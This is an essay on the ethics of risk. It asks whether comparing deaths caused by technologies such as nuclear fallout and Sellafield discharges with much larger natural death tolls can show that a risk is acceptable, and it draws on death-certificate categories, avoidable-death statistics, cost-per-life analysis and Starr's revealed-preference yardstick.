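# Comparing Natural Deaths with Deaths from Engineering Failure as a Way to Judge a Risk

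## What the comparison is and what it might show

People who raise a worry about a technology often hear that far more people die of disease, old age or natural hazards. This reply compares the number of people the technology kills or might kill with the usually much larger number who die anyway. Engineers, regulators, politicians and philosophers have long disagreed about what follows from the comparison. Their disagreement belongs to the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that deals with exposing people to harms that may or may not happen.

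Many of the deaths in the smaller toll come from engineering failure, in which a designed system does not work safely because of a defect, an error or a danger that its makers knew about and did not fix. Others come from systems that work as intended, such as a plant that releases a little radioactive gas every day. The larger toll is mostly natural deaths, meaning deaths from disease or ageing. People sometimes include deaths from storms and earthquakes in it under the looser heading of "deaths from natural causes".

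A British government minister made a typical comparison when answering a letter about cancers caused by fallout from nuclear weapons tests. The minister wrote that fallout from atmospheric tests contributed less than 0.5% of the average yearly radiation dose in the UK, that this could lead to around 25 deaths in the whole population, and that "one may compare this with the 130,000 or so annual cancer deaths" (quoted in Sumner and Gilmour, 1995, *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory*).

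The 25 deaths from fallout are about 0.02% of the 130,000 deaths from cancer, or one for every 5,200. The minister draws no conclusion from this in the quoted passage, but most readers will conclude that 25 deaths are next to nothing and that a sensible person would drop the subject. Sumner and Gilmour, a medical physicist and a philosopher, reply that the comparison cannot make the 25 deaths acceptable.

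### Four questions

A reader who agrees that the deaths are "next to nothing" may be agreeing that the risk is small, that the deaths are not very bad, that imposing the risk is not very wrong, or that people should accept it.

The ratio is most useful for showing how large a risk is. Someone who feared that fallout was a leading cause of cancer in Britain learns that it is not. Even here, the estimate of the risk is the 25, and the 130,000 adds only a sense of scale. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates this with an example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), although he devised it to discuss whether anyone could detect the harm. He imagines three chemicals, each of which gives a cancer to five extra people in every thousand exposed. One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, another raises leukaemia from 10 cases per thousand to 15, and the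 last raises lung cancer from 100 to 105. The harm is the same each time, but as a share of the usual number of cases, the increase is a half for leukaemia, a twentieth for lung cancer, and almost too large to express for the liver cancer.

A death toll doesn't measure how bad the deaths are. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board estimated in 1993 that a fatal accident takes about 35 years off the victim's life on average, and a radiation-induced cancer about 15. By that measure, 875 years of life are lost in 25 fatal accidents and 375 in 25 radiation-induced cancers. Comparing plane crashes with deaths at ninety therefore needs much more justification than the minister's comparison of cancers with cancers.

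The comparison also leaves out whatever wrong there may be in risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm by one's own act or decision. Governments chose to explode the bombs, but nobody chose most of the 130,000 cancers. Many philosophers think it worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one, a distinction they call doing and allowing, and a ratio doesn't show which of the two took place.

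Whether to accept a risk depends on what else one could do. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that every decision of this kind is a choice between alternatives, and that a society therefore has no "single all-purpose number" for the risk it accepts. An acceptable risk, in this sense, is the risk that comes with the best option available. For fallout, the options depend on timing. Before a test, one can still choose not to explode the bomb. Once the fallout is in the soil, hardly any options remain, so a person might sensibly accept the 25 deaths while thinking it outrageous to add 25 more.

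The main views differ on which of these questions the comparison can answer. Some people hold that a death counts the same whatever its cause, and think the two tolls help show how bad a risk is and, ultimately, whether to accept it. Many regulators use ordinary death rates only as a benchmark for how small a new risk should be. Critics such as Sumner and Gilmour deny that the comparison can settle whether a risk is acceptable. Others object that causing a death is a distinct wrong, which counting deaths misses.

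### Individual risk and expected deaths

A figure like the minister's 25 involves two quantities. Individual risk is the chance that a given hazard will kill a particular person in a year. The expected number of deaths is that chance multiplied by the number of people exposed. Hansson lists both a probability and a product of this sort among the technical meanings of "risk", and says the product is the standard one in professional risk analysis.

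Sumner and Gilmour provide the numbers for a worked example from Sellafield, a plant in north-west England that reprocessed used nuclear fuel and released krypton-85, a radioactive gas. Government inspectors estimated in 1992 that one year's releases, at the authorised limit, would give the world's population a collective dose of 123 man-sieverts. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of the effect on the body, and a collective dose in man-sieverts is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed.

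- Average dose: 123 sieverts ÷ 4.5 billion people ≈ 27 billionths of a sievert each, some 100,000 times less than a person gets in a year from natural background radiation.
- Individual risk: one sievert carries roughly a 5% chance of a fatal cancer, so 27 billionths of a sievert carries a chance of about 1 in 750 million.
- Expected deaths: 4.5 billion people × 1 in 750 million = 6.

The individual risk is the risk from a single year's releases, though the cancer might come decades later. The six deaths are an average, so the real number could be three or nine. If everyone runs the same tiny risk independently, the chance that nobody dies is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. So the krypton will almost certainly kill somebody, even though the risk to each person is too small to worry about.

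All of this assumes that radiation has no safe threshold and that the risk is proportional to the dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection and Britain's board both endorsed that assumption, but nobody can check it by counting cases, because six extra cancers would be undetectable among the millions that occur anyway. If there were a threshold above 27 billionths of a sievert, the expected number of deaths would be zero.

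The same calculation works for the minister's letter. With a British population of about 57 million, the individual risk from fallout is about 1 in 2.3 million, and the risk from cancer of any kind is about 1 in 440. The ratio between them is still 5,200, because the same people face both. If the 25 deaths all fell in one town of 5,000 people, the toll and its ratio to the national 130,000 would be the same, but each resident would run a risk of 1 in 200, more than twice the average risk from all cancers.

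Both quantities also leave out who benefits. The krypton victims would almost certainly live outside the UK, as Sumner and Gilmour point out, and would get nothing from the money saved by leaving the gas in the discharges.

### What "natural" means on a death certificate

The larger toll in these comparisons depends on a way of sorting deaths, and the sorting is looser than it looks. In the United States the doctor, medical examiner or coroner who completes a death certificate enters a cause of death, such as a heart attack, and also a manner of death, which is a broad classification by circumstances. Hanzlick, Hunsaker and Davis (2002), in *A Guide For Manner of Death Classification*, written for the National Association of Medical Examiners, call the manner of death an American invention. Officials added it to the standard certificate in 1910, largely to help the people who code deaths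 for statistics. Most states offer five options:

- natural, for deaths "due solely or nearly totally to disease and/or the aging process";
- accident, for a fatal injury or poisoning with little or no evidence that anyone meant harm;
- suicide, for a fatal injury or poisoning that people deliberately inflict on themselves;
- homicide, for a death that results from another person's deliberate act, whether or not that person meant to kill and whether or not a court would find a crime;
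- undetermined, where the evidence points no more strongly to one manner than to another.

A federal handbook from the National Center for Health Statistics also has an entry for cases "pending investigation".

To separate natural deaths from the rest, certifiers often ask the "but-for" question of whether the person would have died at that time without the injury. If not, they should normally use another category, even if the person was already gravely ill. A long delay between the injury and the death makes little difference. If a gunshot paralyses someone and the paralysis leads to a fatal pneumonia ten years later, the death is a homicide.

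The scheme seems to track human causes, but unevenly, and Hanzlick and colleagues admit that consistency is sometimes the best they can offer. Deaths from emphysema caused by smoking and cirrhosis caused by drinking are classed as natural, by long tradition, while death from a single drinking bout is an accident. Death from malaria is natural and death from snakebite is an accident, a distinction they concede is "somewhat arbitrary". If a morphine pump malfunctions and kills a patient, the death is an accident, but if a doctor fails, without malice, to prescribe a drug the patient needed, the death is natural. Freezing to death outdoors is an accident, so "natural" on a death certificate leaves out much of what people mean by a natural hazard.

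A cancer caused by fallout would presumably also be recorded as natural, since doctors could not tell it from any other cancer. The 25 deaths are therefore very likely already included in the 130,000 that the minister compared them with. That total also includes cancers caused by tobacco, alcohol and asbestos.

### Natural and avoidable deaths

Calling a death "natural" can easily suggest that nothing could have prevented it. The Oregon Health Authority's *Cause and Manner of Death*, a page about reviews of children's deaths, describes natural deaths, including those from cancer and heart conditions, as often "not considered to be preventable". That may be fair for a child with a rare tumour, but it is mostly wrong for adults who die before old age.

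An avoidable death is one that prevention or treatment could have averted. Some natural deaths are avoidable and some are not, and the same is true of unnatural deaths.

| | Avoidable | Not avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Lung cancer from radon gas in a house where nobody tested for it | Heart failure at 97, after good care throughout |
| Human-caused | An overdose from a morphine pump that malfunctions | A fatal reaction to a drug the patient needed, with no earlier sign of allergy and prompt treatment |

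The boundary between the rows is unclear, as one would expect from the certificates. Chemotherapy can destroy a patient's bone marrow and lead to a fatal infection. Although doctors chose to give the drug and it led to the death, Hanzlick and colleagues prefer to call the death natural, partly because the treatment may have prolonged the patient's life.

Radon is the clearest example of a natural hazard that officials do not ask people to accept. It is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil and collects in buildings. Sumner and Gilmour report that it accounts for about half the average British dose from natural background radiation, and that in the early 1990s the National Radiological Protection Board linked it to 2,500 lung cancer deaths a year, 100 times the minister's figure for fallout. The radon deaths were as statistical as the fallout deaths, since nobody could identify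 the victims. Officials still advised people in homes with high concentrations to reduce them, when they could have dismissed the 2,500 deaths as 2% of 130,000. Householders can do something about radon, and that mattered more than whether the gas was natural.

Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, estimates that about 1.0 million people under 75 died in the EU in 2023 from diseases and conditions that prevention or treatment could have averted. It classes 655,321 of these deaths as preventable, meaning that effective public health measures could have averted them. Lung cancer caused 135,584 of the preventable deaths, more than any other cause. Eurostat classes another 376,434 deaths as treatable, meaning that high-quality healthcare could have averted them. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, killed 145,689 people, and Eurostat divides those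 deaths evenly between preventable and treatable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds over 3 million avoidable deaths under 75 across 36 countries in the same year. According to data.europa.eu's *Health and well-being in the EU*, 1.6 million people in the EU died before 75 in 2022, and only a third of them died from causes classed as unavoidable.

Accidents and suicides also count as preventable deaths (Euronews, 2025), so these totals include both natural deaths and others. Statisticians sort the deaths by cause without examining each case, and the age limit excludes a death at 76 from a neglected heart attack. The OECD offers the indicator only as a "starting point" for judging health systems.

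The differences between countries are better evidence that many of these deaths were not inevitable. Eurostat's age-adjusted figures are 498.5 avoidable deaths per 100,000 people in Latvia and 152.6 in Cyprus. The number of avoidable deaths also changes from year to year, so deaths from disease are not a fixed baseline for judging other risks. The OECD put the EU total at 1.26 million in 2021, when COVID-19 caused 24% of the preventable deaths.

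### Engels on "social murder"

If most early deaths are avoidable, one can ask who failed to prevent them. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, the German socialist who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, asked this about early deaths among the English working class and called them murder.

In *Condition of the Working Class in England*, Engels defines manslaughter as injuring someone who then dies of the injury, and murder as doing so knowing that the injury will kill. He argues that society, by which he means the class that holds political power, places thousands of workers in conditions in which they cannot stay healthy or live long, and uses the law to keep them there. It knows that they will die early and lets the conditions continue. Engels calls this "social murder", a phrase he takes from workers' newspapers. He thinks people fail to recognise the crime because "the death of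 the victim seems a natural one", and he grants that the offence is "more one of omission than of commission".

Much of Engels's evidence was official or medical. Leading physicians had reported that a single badly ventilated court or undrained blind alley was enough to cause fever. A Dr Alison had found that typhus followed each commercial crisis or bad harvest in Ireland and Scotland. In Liverpool and its suburb West Derby, about 31 people per thousand died each year, against 22 in England and Wales as a whole, and Engels blames society for the extra nine. The figures are not adjusted for age or for sick migrants arriving from the countryside, so bad housing and low wages may not account for all nine. Under the American guide, a medical examiner today would class a death from typhus, which lice carry, as natural.

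Some still make this charge. The European Trade Union Confederation's *One million ‘avoidable deaths’ shows austerity kills* treats Eurostat's count for 2022 as a toll of cuts in public spending. The count is not enough to support that claim, because it tallies deaths from listed conditions without estimating how many of those people would have lived under a larger budget.

A critic can say that Engels stretches causation too far. Medical examiners ask whether a person would have died but for a particular cause. The typhus victim would have lived but for the landlord's damp cellar, and the same may be true of the doctor's fee, the failed harvest, the price of piped water, and the vote of every member of Parliament who opposed paying for drains, so the question does not identify who killed him. Hanzlick and colleagues meet a smaller version of this problem with the weather. When heat or cold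 brings on the death of someone already seriously ill, they advise certifiers to call the death natural, because such causal links are "too vague and difficult to establish". Otherwise, they ask, would a high pollen count that worsened someone's emphysema make the death an accident?

This weakens the case for the word "murder" more than it weakens the causal claim. A certifier has to decide the cause of a single death, and it may well be impossible to establish what bad drains contributed to it. Engels's evidence concerns populations, where one can compare towns, or good years with bad, and estimate how many more people die. Radiation scientists also work from populations, estimating the risk from groups such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and extrapolating to small doses. Anyone who accepts the minister's figure of 25 deaths from bomb tests already accepts that a decision can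 kill people whom no certificate will identify, and it would be odd to reject this for drains.

Blame is harder to assign. Engels's concession about omission leaves him open to the objection that most people judge a failure to build sewers less harshly than a stabbing. He can answer part of this objection, because on his account the law also forced the workers to stay in a place that was killing them, which is more than an omission.

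## The view that a death counts the same whatever its cause

On this view, a death is equally bad whether a blocked artery or a faulty machine causes it, so Engels's question of whom to blame for early deaths is the wrong place to start. People who hold this view respond to a danger by asking how many lives it takes and how many of those they could save. B. Bridges, who held it, wrote to Sumner in 1993 that there was no reason to treat deaths from radiation differently from deaths in mining accidents, gas explosions or helicopter crashes. Sumner and Gilmour quote the letter to attack it. They too find it hard to accept that causing one kind of death differs morally from causing another, but they disagree with Bridges about what follows from this.

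### What the victim loses

The philosophical support for the view is the deprivation account of why death is bad, which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel set out in his essay "Death" (1970). Nagel argued that death is bad because it takes away the life the person would otherwise have had, even though nobody is left to feel anything. On this account, Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82.

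Nothing in this account depends on how the death came about. Suppose two women of 45 die on the same morning, one because a coronary artery blocks and the other because a safety valve sticks and a boiler bursts. If each would otherwise have lived to 80, each has lost 35 years. The maker of the valve may deserve to go to prison, but that doesn't make the second woman's loss any larger. (Whether a neutral rescuer should still favour victims of negligence is a separate question.)

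The account also counts natural deaths in full. Nagel thought that a limit can be a misfortune even if it is normal for the species. If everyone were bound to die in agony, the agony would be no easier to bear for being inevitable. Likewise, a fatal heart attack at 60 is a loss to the person who dies, even though heart attacks are common.

On this account, though, two deaths count the same only if the losses are equal. Someone who relies on it should consider the years lost as well as the number of deaths, and so should worry more about a fatal accident, which takes an average of 35 years of life, than about a death from radiation-induced cancer, which takes 15. Sumner and Gilmour disagree. They point out, fairly, that a slow death from cancer may be worse for the person than a sudden one on the road. They also argue that nobody can know that late deaths are a smaller loss, because some old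 people may have a greater capacity for happiness than the young, and that appealing to the expected loss doesn't help, because it replaces actual consequences with hypothetical ones. But their own figure of six deaths from krypton-85 is also an expectation, so this last argument would rule it out as a guide too.

Their better point is that doctors who have one treatment and two patients may reasonably choose the younger patient, but this doesn't permit anyone to expose old people to radiation. We can use the deprivation account to judge how much a victim loses, but not to decide who may impose the loss.

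### Lists of risks

If every death is an equal loss, and money spent on a rare cause of death can't also be spent on a common one, a society that spends heavily on rare causes will lose people it could have saved. The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason*, complain that American regulation targets risks that attract political attention, such as newly identified carcinogens, when changes in how people live could bring larger gains. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, discusses this complaint and observes that most people who die early in industrialised countries die from "private killers" such as heart disease, smoking and obesity rather than in collective disasters.

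In 1987 staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems and put indoor radon near the top, while much of the agency's money went to lesser risks such as toxic waste dumps. Passell (1989), in *The Risk Debate*, quotes their conclusion that the agency's priorities "appear more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks".

In *Risk*, a BBC lecture, Victor, Lord Rothschild (1978), a zoologist who had run the British government's policy think tank, proposed an index of risks to guide the public on "when to flap and when not". He said there was no point in "getting into a panic about the risks of life" until one had compared the risks that worry one with those that don't but perhaps should. This advice is modest if it means checking the size of a danger before worrying about it, but much bolder if it means that a low place in the index makes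 a danger acceptable, an inference that Hansson calls the sheer size fallacy.

The physicist Richard Wilson supplied something like an index within months. Wilson (1979), in *Analyzing the daily risks of life*, listed activities that each add one chance in a million of dying. To see how small that is, consider that about 840 in every 100,000 Americans died in 2003, which works out at roughly one chance in a million per person per hour, averaged over all ages. The list, which the University of Delaware's *Risks That Increase Probability of Death by One in a Million* reproduces, includes:

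- smoking 1.4 cigarettes (cancer and heart disease);
- drinking half a litre of wine (cirrhosis of the liver);
- travelling 10 miles by bicycle (accident);
- flying 1,000 miles by jet (accident);
- having a single X-ray of the chest (radiation-induced cancer);
- eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter (cancer of the liver, from a mould poison called aflatoxin);
- drinking 30 cans of diet soda (cancer from saccharin);
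- living within 5 miles of a nuclear reactor for 50 years (cancer from radiation after an accident).

One can check some of Wilson's entries against a later table of annual death rates, published on Econlib by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the software engineer Adam Wildavsky. They put the extra risk of smoking a pack a day at 300 in 100,000 a year. Spread over 7,300 cigarettes, that is one chance in a million for every 2.4 cigarettes, which is close enough to Wilson's 1.4. For the same risk, their figures imply about 36 cans of diet drink, compared with Wilson's 30, and roughly 350 tablespoons of peanut butter, compared with his 40.

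One might expect a ninefold gap for a risk that nobody can observe directly. Nobody has ever counted deaths from saccharin the way police can count dead cyclists. The figures for saccharin and aflatoxin are based on the assumption that the danger shrinks in proportion to the dose, and the Wildavskys add that if there is a safe threshold, the true risk is probably zero. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. Wilson presents well-measured risks and guesses in the same format, so the reader can't tell which is which.

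Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee's *Catalog of risks* (1979) uses a measure that fits the deprivation account better: loss of life expectancy, which is the years a hazard's victims lose, averaged over everyone who faces it. If a type of accident eventually kills one person in a hundred and its victims lose 35 years each, the loss is 0.35 years, or about 128 days per person. If radiation-induced cancers killed the same number of people but took 15 years from each, the loss would be about 55 days per person.

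| Hazard | Average loss of life expectancy (days) |
|---|---|
| Being an unmarried man | 3,500 |
| Heart disease | 2,100 |
| Being a coal miner | 1,100 |
| Cancer | 980 |
| Stroke | 520 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 207 |
| Accidents at home | 95 |
| Drinking coffee | 6 |
| Reactor accidents, if all US electricity were nuclear | 0.02 to 2 |

The two figures for reactors, one from a government study and the other from its critics, differ a hundredfold. Even the critics' figure is about a thousandth of the loss from heart disease. Cohen and Lee concluded that the ordering should, to some approximation, be "society's order of priorities". They complained that items near the bottom, especially radiation, received a great deal of attention while much larger problems received little.

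It is hard to see how a government could follow this ordering, which would put unmarried men first. Some of them are unmarried because they are ill, so marriage would not recover 3,500 days for each of them. The table also averages the loss from coal mining over miners only, but the loss from heart disease over everybody. There were about a quarter of a million coal miners among 225 million Americans at the time, so the miners' 1,100 days come to little more than one day per head of population. On that basis, mining would fall from near the top of the table to below coffee, although the danger to each miner would not change.

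The ordering also shifts over time. ACSH's *How To Rank Risks*, a short version of Cohen's 1991 ranking, puts heart disease at 4.4 years, down from 5.7, and stroke at 250 days, less than half the earlier figure. The figure for cancer rose from 2.7 years to 3.4.

### Lives saved per dollar

Economists and lawyers made the argument more careful by considering cost. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, defends this version in *Your Money or Your Life*, his New Republic review of *Priceless* by the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of a policy's benefits with its costs, ask why anyone would spend $10 million to save one or two people if the same sum could save a thousand.

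To apply this view, an agency needs a limit on what it will spend to prevent a death. Many use the value of a statistical life, the money a society will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. At the time of the review, the Environmental Protection Agency used $6.1 million. The figure came from studies of wages, which found that American workers earned on average about $61 more a year for facing an extra one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal accident. Among 100,000 such workers, one extra death would be expected, and their extra pay would total $6.1 million, which is a sum of payments for small risks rather than the price of a particular person's life.

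Sunstein applies the method to arsenic in drinking water, using made-up but plausible numbers. In the example, cutting the limit from ten parts per billion to three would cost $900 million a year and prevent at most five deaths. That is at least $180 million per death prevented, about 30 times the agency's own value. For comparison, Sunstein mentions a rule on airborne particles that the agency expected to prevent more than 300 deaths a year.

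Ackerman and Heinzerling think the studies that found wild inconsistency in American regulation were misleading, and call their findings "urban legends". The studies found that some rules cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars per life saved. But rules that prevent few deaths may still prevent a great deal of illness and damage to ecosystems, and the studies left those benefits out. The studies also discounted future lives as if they were money. At 7% a year, the rate federal analysts used, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $260 today, so 1,000 cancers prevented in twenty years count as 260. A rule that costs $5 million per cancer prevented then appears to cost $19 million. For a poison that takes decades to kill, this discounting can account for much of the supposed waste.

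Sunstein agrees that regulators should count non-fatal harms, that they had not thought hard enough about discounting lives, and that people dread some deaths more than others, a difference that some official values reflect. But he doesn't think these faults are a reason to stop counting, and he seems to be right. If the old studies got the cost per life wrong, the remedy is to estimate it better.

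Ackerman and Heinzerling reply more radically that resources are ultimately limited, but nobody has shown that we are anywhere near the limit in protecting health. If we are far from it, a society could afford both the arsenic rule and the air rule. Sunstein answers that adopting both may be possible without being best, since people would pay for the arsenic rule through their water bills. Shrader-Frechette (2005), a philosopher of science with environmentalist sympathies, argues similarly against other critics of the method in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*. There isn't enough money to save every life, so anyone who rejects the method must still explain how to share out protection, which critics seldom do. She also notes that analysts can give extra weight to risks that fall unfairly on some people.

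Counting lives per dollar can favour more regulation. Sunstein points to the removal of lead from American petrol, which cost-benefit studies strongly supported.

### The Sellafield effluent plant

Sumner and Gilmour quote a complaint of this kind from Britain. In a 1993 letter to Greenpeace Japan, P. Winter wrote that a plant for treating slightly radioactive liquid waste at Sellafield had cost £500 million "to prevent two theoretical deaths per year", and that the community would have gained more from other schemes. These deaths are theoretical in the same way as those from krypton-85.

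The letter doesn't say how long the plant would last. Another effluent plant at Sellafield offers a guide, since its builders designed it for 30 years and, according to Sellafield Ltd's *SIXEP at 40*, staff were still running it 40 years after it opened in 1985. Over 30 years:

- Deaths prevented: 2 a year × 30 years = 60.
- Cost per death prevented: £500 million ÷ 60 ≈ £8.3 million.

Over 40 years the cost falls to £6.25 million per death. Both figures ignore running costs, which would raise them.

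British officials put a much lower value on preventing a death. In July 2016 the nuclear regulator, the Health and Safety Executive and several government departments used a figure of £1.83 million. A transport minister had earlier given Parliament a figure of £1.14 million for road and rail schemes, in prices closer to those of the plant (Hansard, 2002). For each death prevented, the plant therefore cost four to five times the 2016 figure and about seven times the earlier one. To justify £500 million at £1.83 million a death, it would have had to prevent about 273 deaths, or nine a year for 30 years.

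Several of the inputs to this calculation are open to dispute. Philip Thomas and Ian Waddington, whose review features in the University of Bristol's *Research review shows that safety is valued too low*, found no basis in evidence for the £1.83 million figure and suggested that it may need to be between £16 million and £22 million. At £16 million, the plant costs about half of what society should be willing to pay. Whether the plant is worth its cost therefore depends on a benchmark that experts dispute by a factor of ten.

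Part of the £500 million may also have paid for benefits other than preventing deaths. The UK government's *SIXEP Continuity Plant (SCP) Full Business Case*, a summary business case for a newer Sellafield plant, describes effluent treatment as a legal requirement and as essential to the site's work on its most hazardous waste. If half the cost of the older plant went on benefits like these, the cost per death prevented would be about £4.2 million, still more than twice the 2016 value.

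Someone who holds that a death counts the same whatever its cause can hardly say that it counts for less abroad, and so has to count deaths worldwide. In Hansard's *Sellafield Emissions*, a minister estimated that a year's proposed discharges to the air from the whole site would cause rather less than one extra death in the UK over the next few decades. He said that this ruled out any sensible estimate of cost, but inspectors' figures for krypton-85 alone implied six deaths across the world.

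Sumner and Gilmour reply to Winter that the money saved by not building the plant would very probably not have gone to other schemes that benefit the community. This is a reasonable guess about politics, since a nuclear company that skips a filter doesn't give the savings to a hospital. The strength of the complaint that the plant wasted money that could have saved more people therefore depends on how likely the money was to have saved them.

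One objection to their reply is that money not spent on a filter goes to customers, taxpayers or shareholders instead, and richer people tend to live longer. The Wildavskys quote an estimate by the engineer and lawyer Peter Huber that a 15% rise in income improves the safety of a 45-year-old man in manufacturing as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Such estimates are shaky, because good health also helps people earn more.

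The other answer is that some budgets do force a choice. The UK Department for Transport's Safer Roads Fund has invested £195 million in dangerous English A-roads, which a report forecasts will prevent 2,700 deaths and serious injuries over 20 years, according to Road Safety GB's *Safer Roads Fund will deliver £1.25bn social benefit* (2026). That is about £72,000 for each death or serious injury. Roughly 17 people are seriously injured on British roads for each one who dies, so perhaps 150 of the 2,700 would be deaths. Even ignoring the injuries, the cost would be about £1.3 million per death prevented, less than a sixth of the cost at Sellafield. An official dividing one road budget between two junctions should compare them this way. The comparison is much less relevant between a road budget and a nuclear company's accounts, because no one has the power to move money from one to the other.

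### What the next pound buys

Even if someone does have that power, it doesn't follow that they should spend the money on the biggest killer. Suppose heart disease kills 100,000 people a year, and another £10 million for treatment would save five of them, at £2 million each. A faulty component in a heating boiler kills 20 people a year, and a £1 million recall would save 15 of them, at about £67,000 each. Heart disease kills 5,000 times as many people, but the recall is 30 times better value. To choose between them, the person needs to know how many deaths the money would prevent, which the current death tolls don't show.

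Besides hazards, Cohen and Lee's catalogue lists a few remedies with the days of life each would add. Ambulances equipped to treat heart attacks would add 125 days and air bags in cars 50. Heart disease takes about ten times as many days of life as motor accidents (2,100 against 207), but the ambulances would add only two and a half times as many days as the air bags. Choosing between the remedies would also require knowing their prices, which could easily reverse their ranking.

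A death toll can also be small because people are already spending money to keep it small. In the United States at the start of the twentieth century, measles killed 10 people in every 100,000 each year. In 1980, the Wildavskys report, it killed 10 people in the whole country. Anyone who set priorities by the number of deaths would put measles at the bottom of the list and stop paying for vaccines, and the deaths would come back. Likewise, a well-run airline or a nuclear site that filters its waste causes few deaths partly because of the spending that the comparison makes look excessive.

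If every death counts the same, a death toll also matters just as much when it is a small share of all deaths. Passell describes the toll of the Chernobyl disaster as "barely visible against the canvas of natural hazards", because the reactor would cause at most 17,400 of the 513 million cancer deaths eventually expected among people in the fallout's path, or one in 29,000. Preventing those 17,400 deaths would still have been worth about $106 billion at the $6.1 million per death that the Environmental Protection Agency later used.

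If a death counts the same whatever its cause, the useful figure is the cost per death averted, which can differ enormously for the same deaths. Cancelling the bomb tests would have averted the 25 fallout cancers and saved the price of the bombs, so each death averted would have had a negative cost unless the tests had some military value. Removing the fallout from the soil of a whole country to avert the same 25 cancers would be very expensive.

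## The use of background death rates to set safety limits

To calculate the cost per death averted, a regulator needs to know what each safer design would cost and how many deaths it would prevent. Often nobody knows, especially when the technology is new. An older and simpler method is to allow a new technology to add only a small fraction of the background risk, which is the chance of death people already face from all other causes. Ordinary death rates then serve as a scale for judging whether an added risk is small, and the regulator doesn't have to put a price on a life or estimate what the technology is worth.

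### Chauncey Starr's yardstick

The best-known argument for such a scale came from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, who published it in *Science* in 1969. Starr used past accident statistics to estimate how much risk a society accepts in return for the benefits of a technology. Economists call this approach revealed preferences, a term Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 for the idea that shoppers show what they prefer by what they buy. Gough (1990) explains in *A review of the literature pertaining to 'perceived' risk and 'acceptable' risk* that Starr had to assume, in applying this to a whole country, that society has already settled on a balance of risk and benefit that it finds acceptable.

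Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit in the money that people spent on an activity or gained from it. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote three results:

- The public seems willing to accept "voluntary" risks roughly 1,000 times greater than "involuntary" ones.
- The risk of death from disease appears to be "a psychological yardstick" for how acceptable other risks are.
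- The risk people accept is crudely proportional to the third power of the benefit.

If acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, people should accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit, and a thousand times the risk for ten times the benefit.

Gough also lists the finding that the risk people tolerate from voluntary activities is close to the risk of death from disease. Disease accounts for most of the average American's one-in-a-million risk of dying in any given hour. If people accept a thousandth of that risk from things they haven't chosen, the limit for someone exposed around the clock would be one in a billion per hour, or about 1 in 114,000 a year.

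Starr's evidence for the yardstick came partly from cars. As more Americans took up driving, the risk per hour fell and levelled off just below the risk from disease. Because almost everyone was exposed by then, Starr thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgement" on how much risk was acceptable.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics who wrote a newspaper column, attacked the method in January 1970 in *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution*. Starr had counted four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of conventional generating capacity and used this figure to judge nuclear plants. By that measure, a million-kilowatt nuclear plant would make up for a radiation release that caused ten fatal cancers by running for only two and a half years. Lederberg thought such studies relied on "shaky data and contrived models" because nobody had anything better.

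In a reply (1970), Starr protested that the article had made no attempt "to establish or advocate social value criteria". He said it was an approximate, exploratory description of the trade-offs that society had made. The power station example was meant to show that owners protecting a large investment may need more safety than the public would demand. This is a fair defence of the article, but the yardstick is useful to a regulator only if it shows what level of risk is acceptable.

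### Otway and Cohen's reanalysis

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen, who worked on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a research institute near Vienna, worried that people were citing Starr's results as if they were laws of human behaviour. They refitted the curves to the same data by computer.

Part of the evidence for the third power came from miners, whose accident rates seemed to rise with the cube of their wages. Otway and Cohen pointed out that most of a miner's wage is for the work itself and would be paid even if the mine were perfectly safe. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average pay for basic services in coal mining in 1967, the cubic relationship disappeared and risk rose roughly in line with the extra pay. They also found that larger mines generally paid more and had fewer accidents than small ones, the opposite of what one would expect if wages compensated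 for danger. Other researchers added data from other kinds of mining and from various states, and found no relationship that they thought justified.

The rest of the evidence came from activities that Starr had sorted into voluntary and involuntary. For voluntary activities, Otway and Cohen found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 instead of 8. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. The other three gave roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 64.

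The lines for voluntary and involuntary risks have such different slopes that they cross, so the distance between them depends on where it is measured, and a ratio of 1,000 has no general meaning. The measurements of benefit were also uncertain. Starr estimated that electricity was worth about $1,000 a year to each American, based on how much national output would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the utility industry's sales, and didn't claim that either figure was correct. If the third-power rule were true, a tenfold error in the benefit would change the acceptable risk a thousandfold, as much as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

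Critics raised a simpler objection to the argument from cars. While car travel per head rose about sevenfold, inflation-adjusted disposable income roughly quadrupled. People may have driven more because they could afford cars, and the risk of driving may have ended up near the risk from disease by coincidence.

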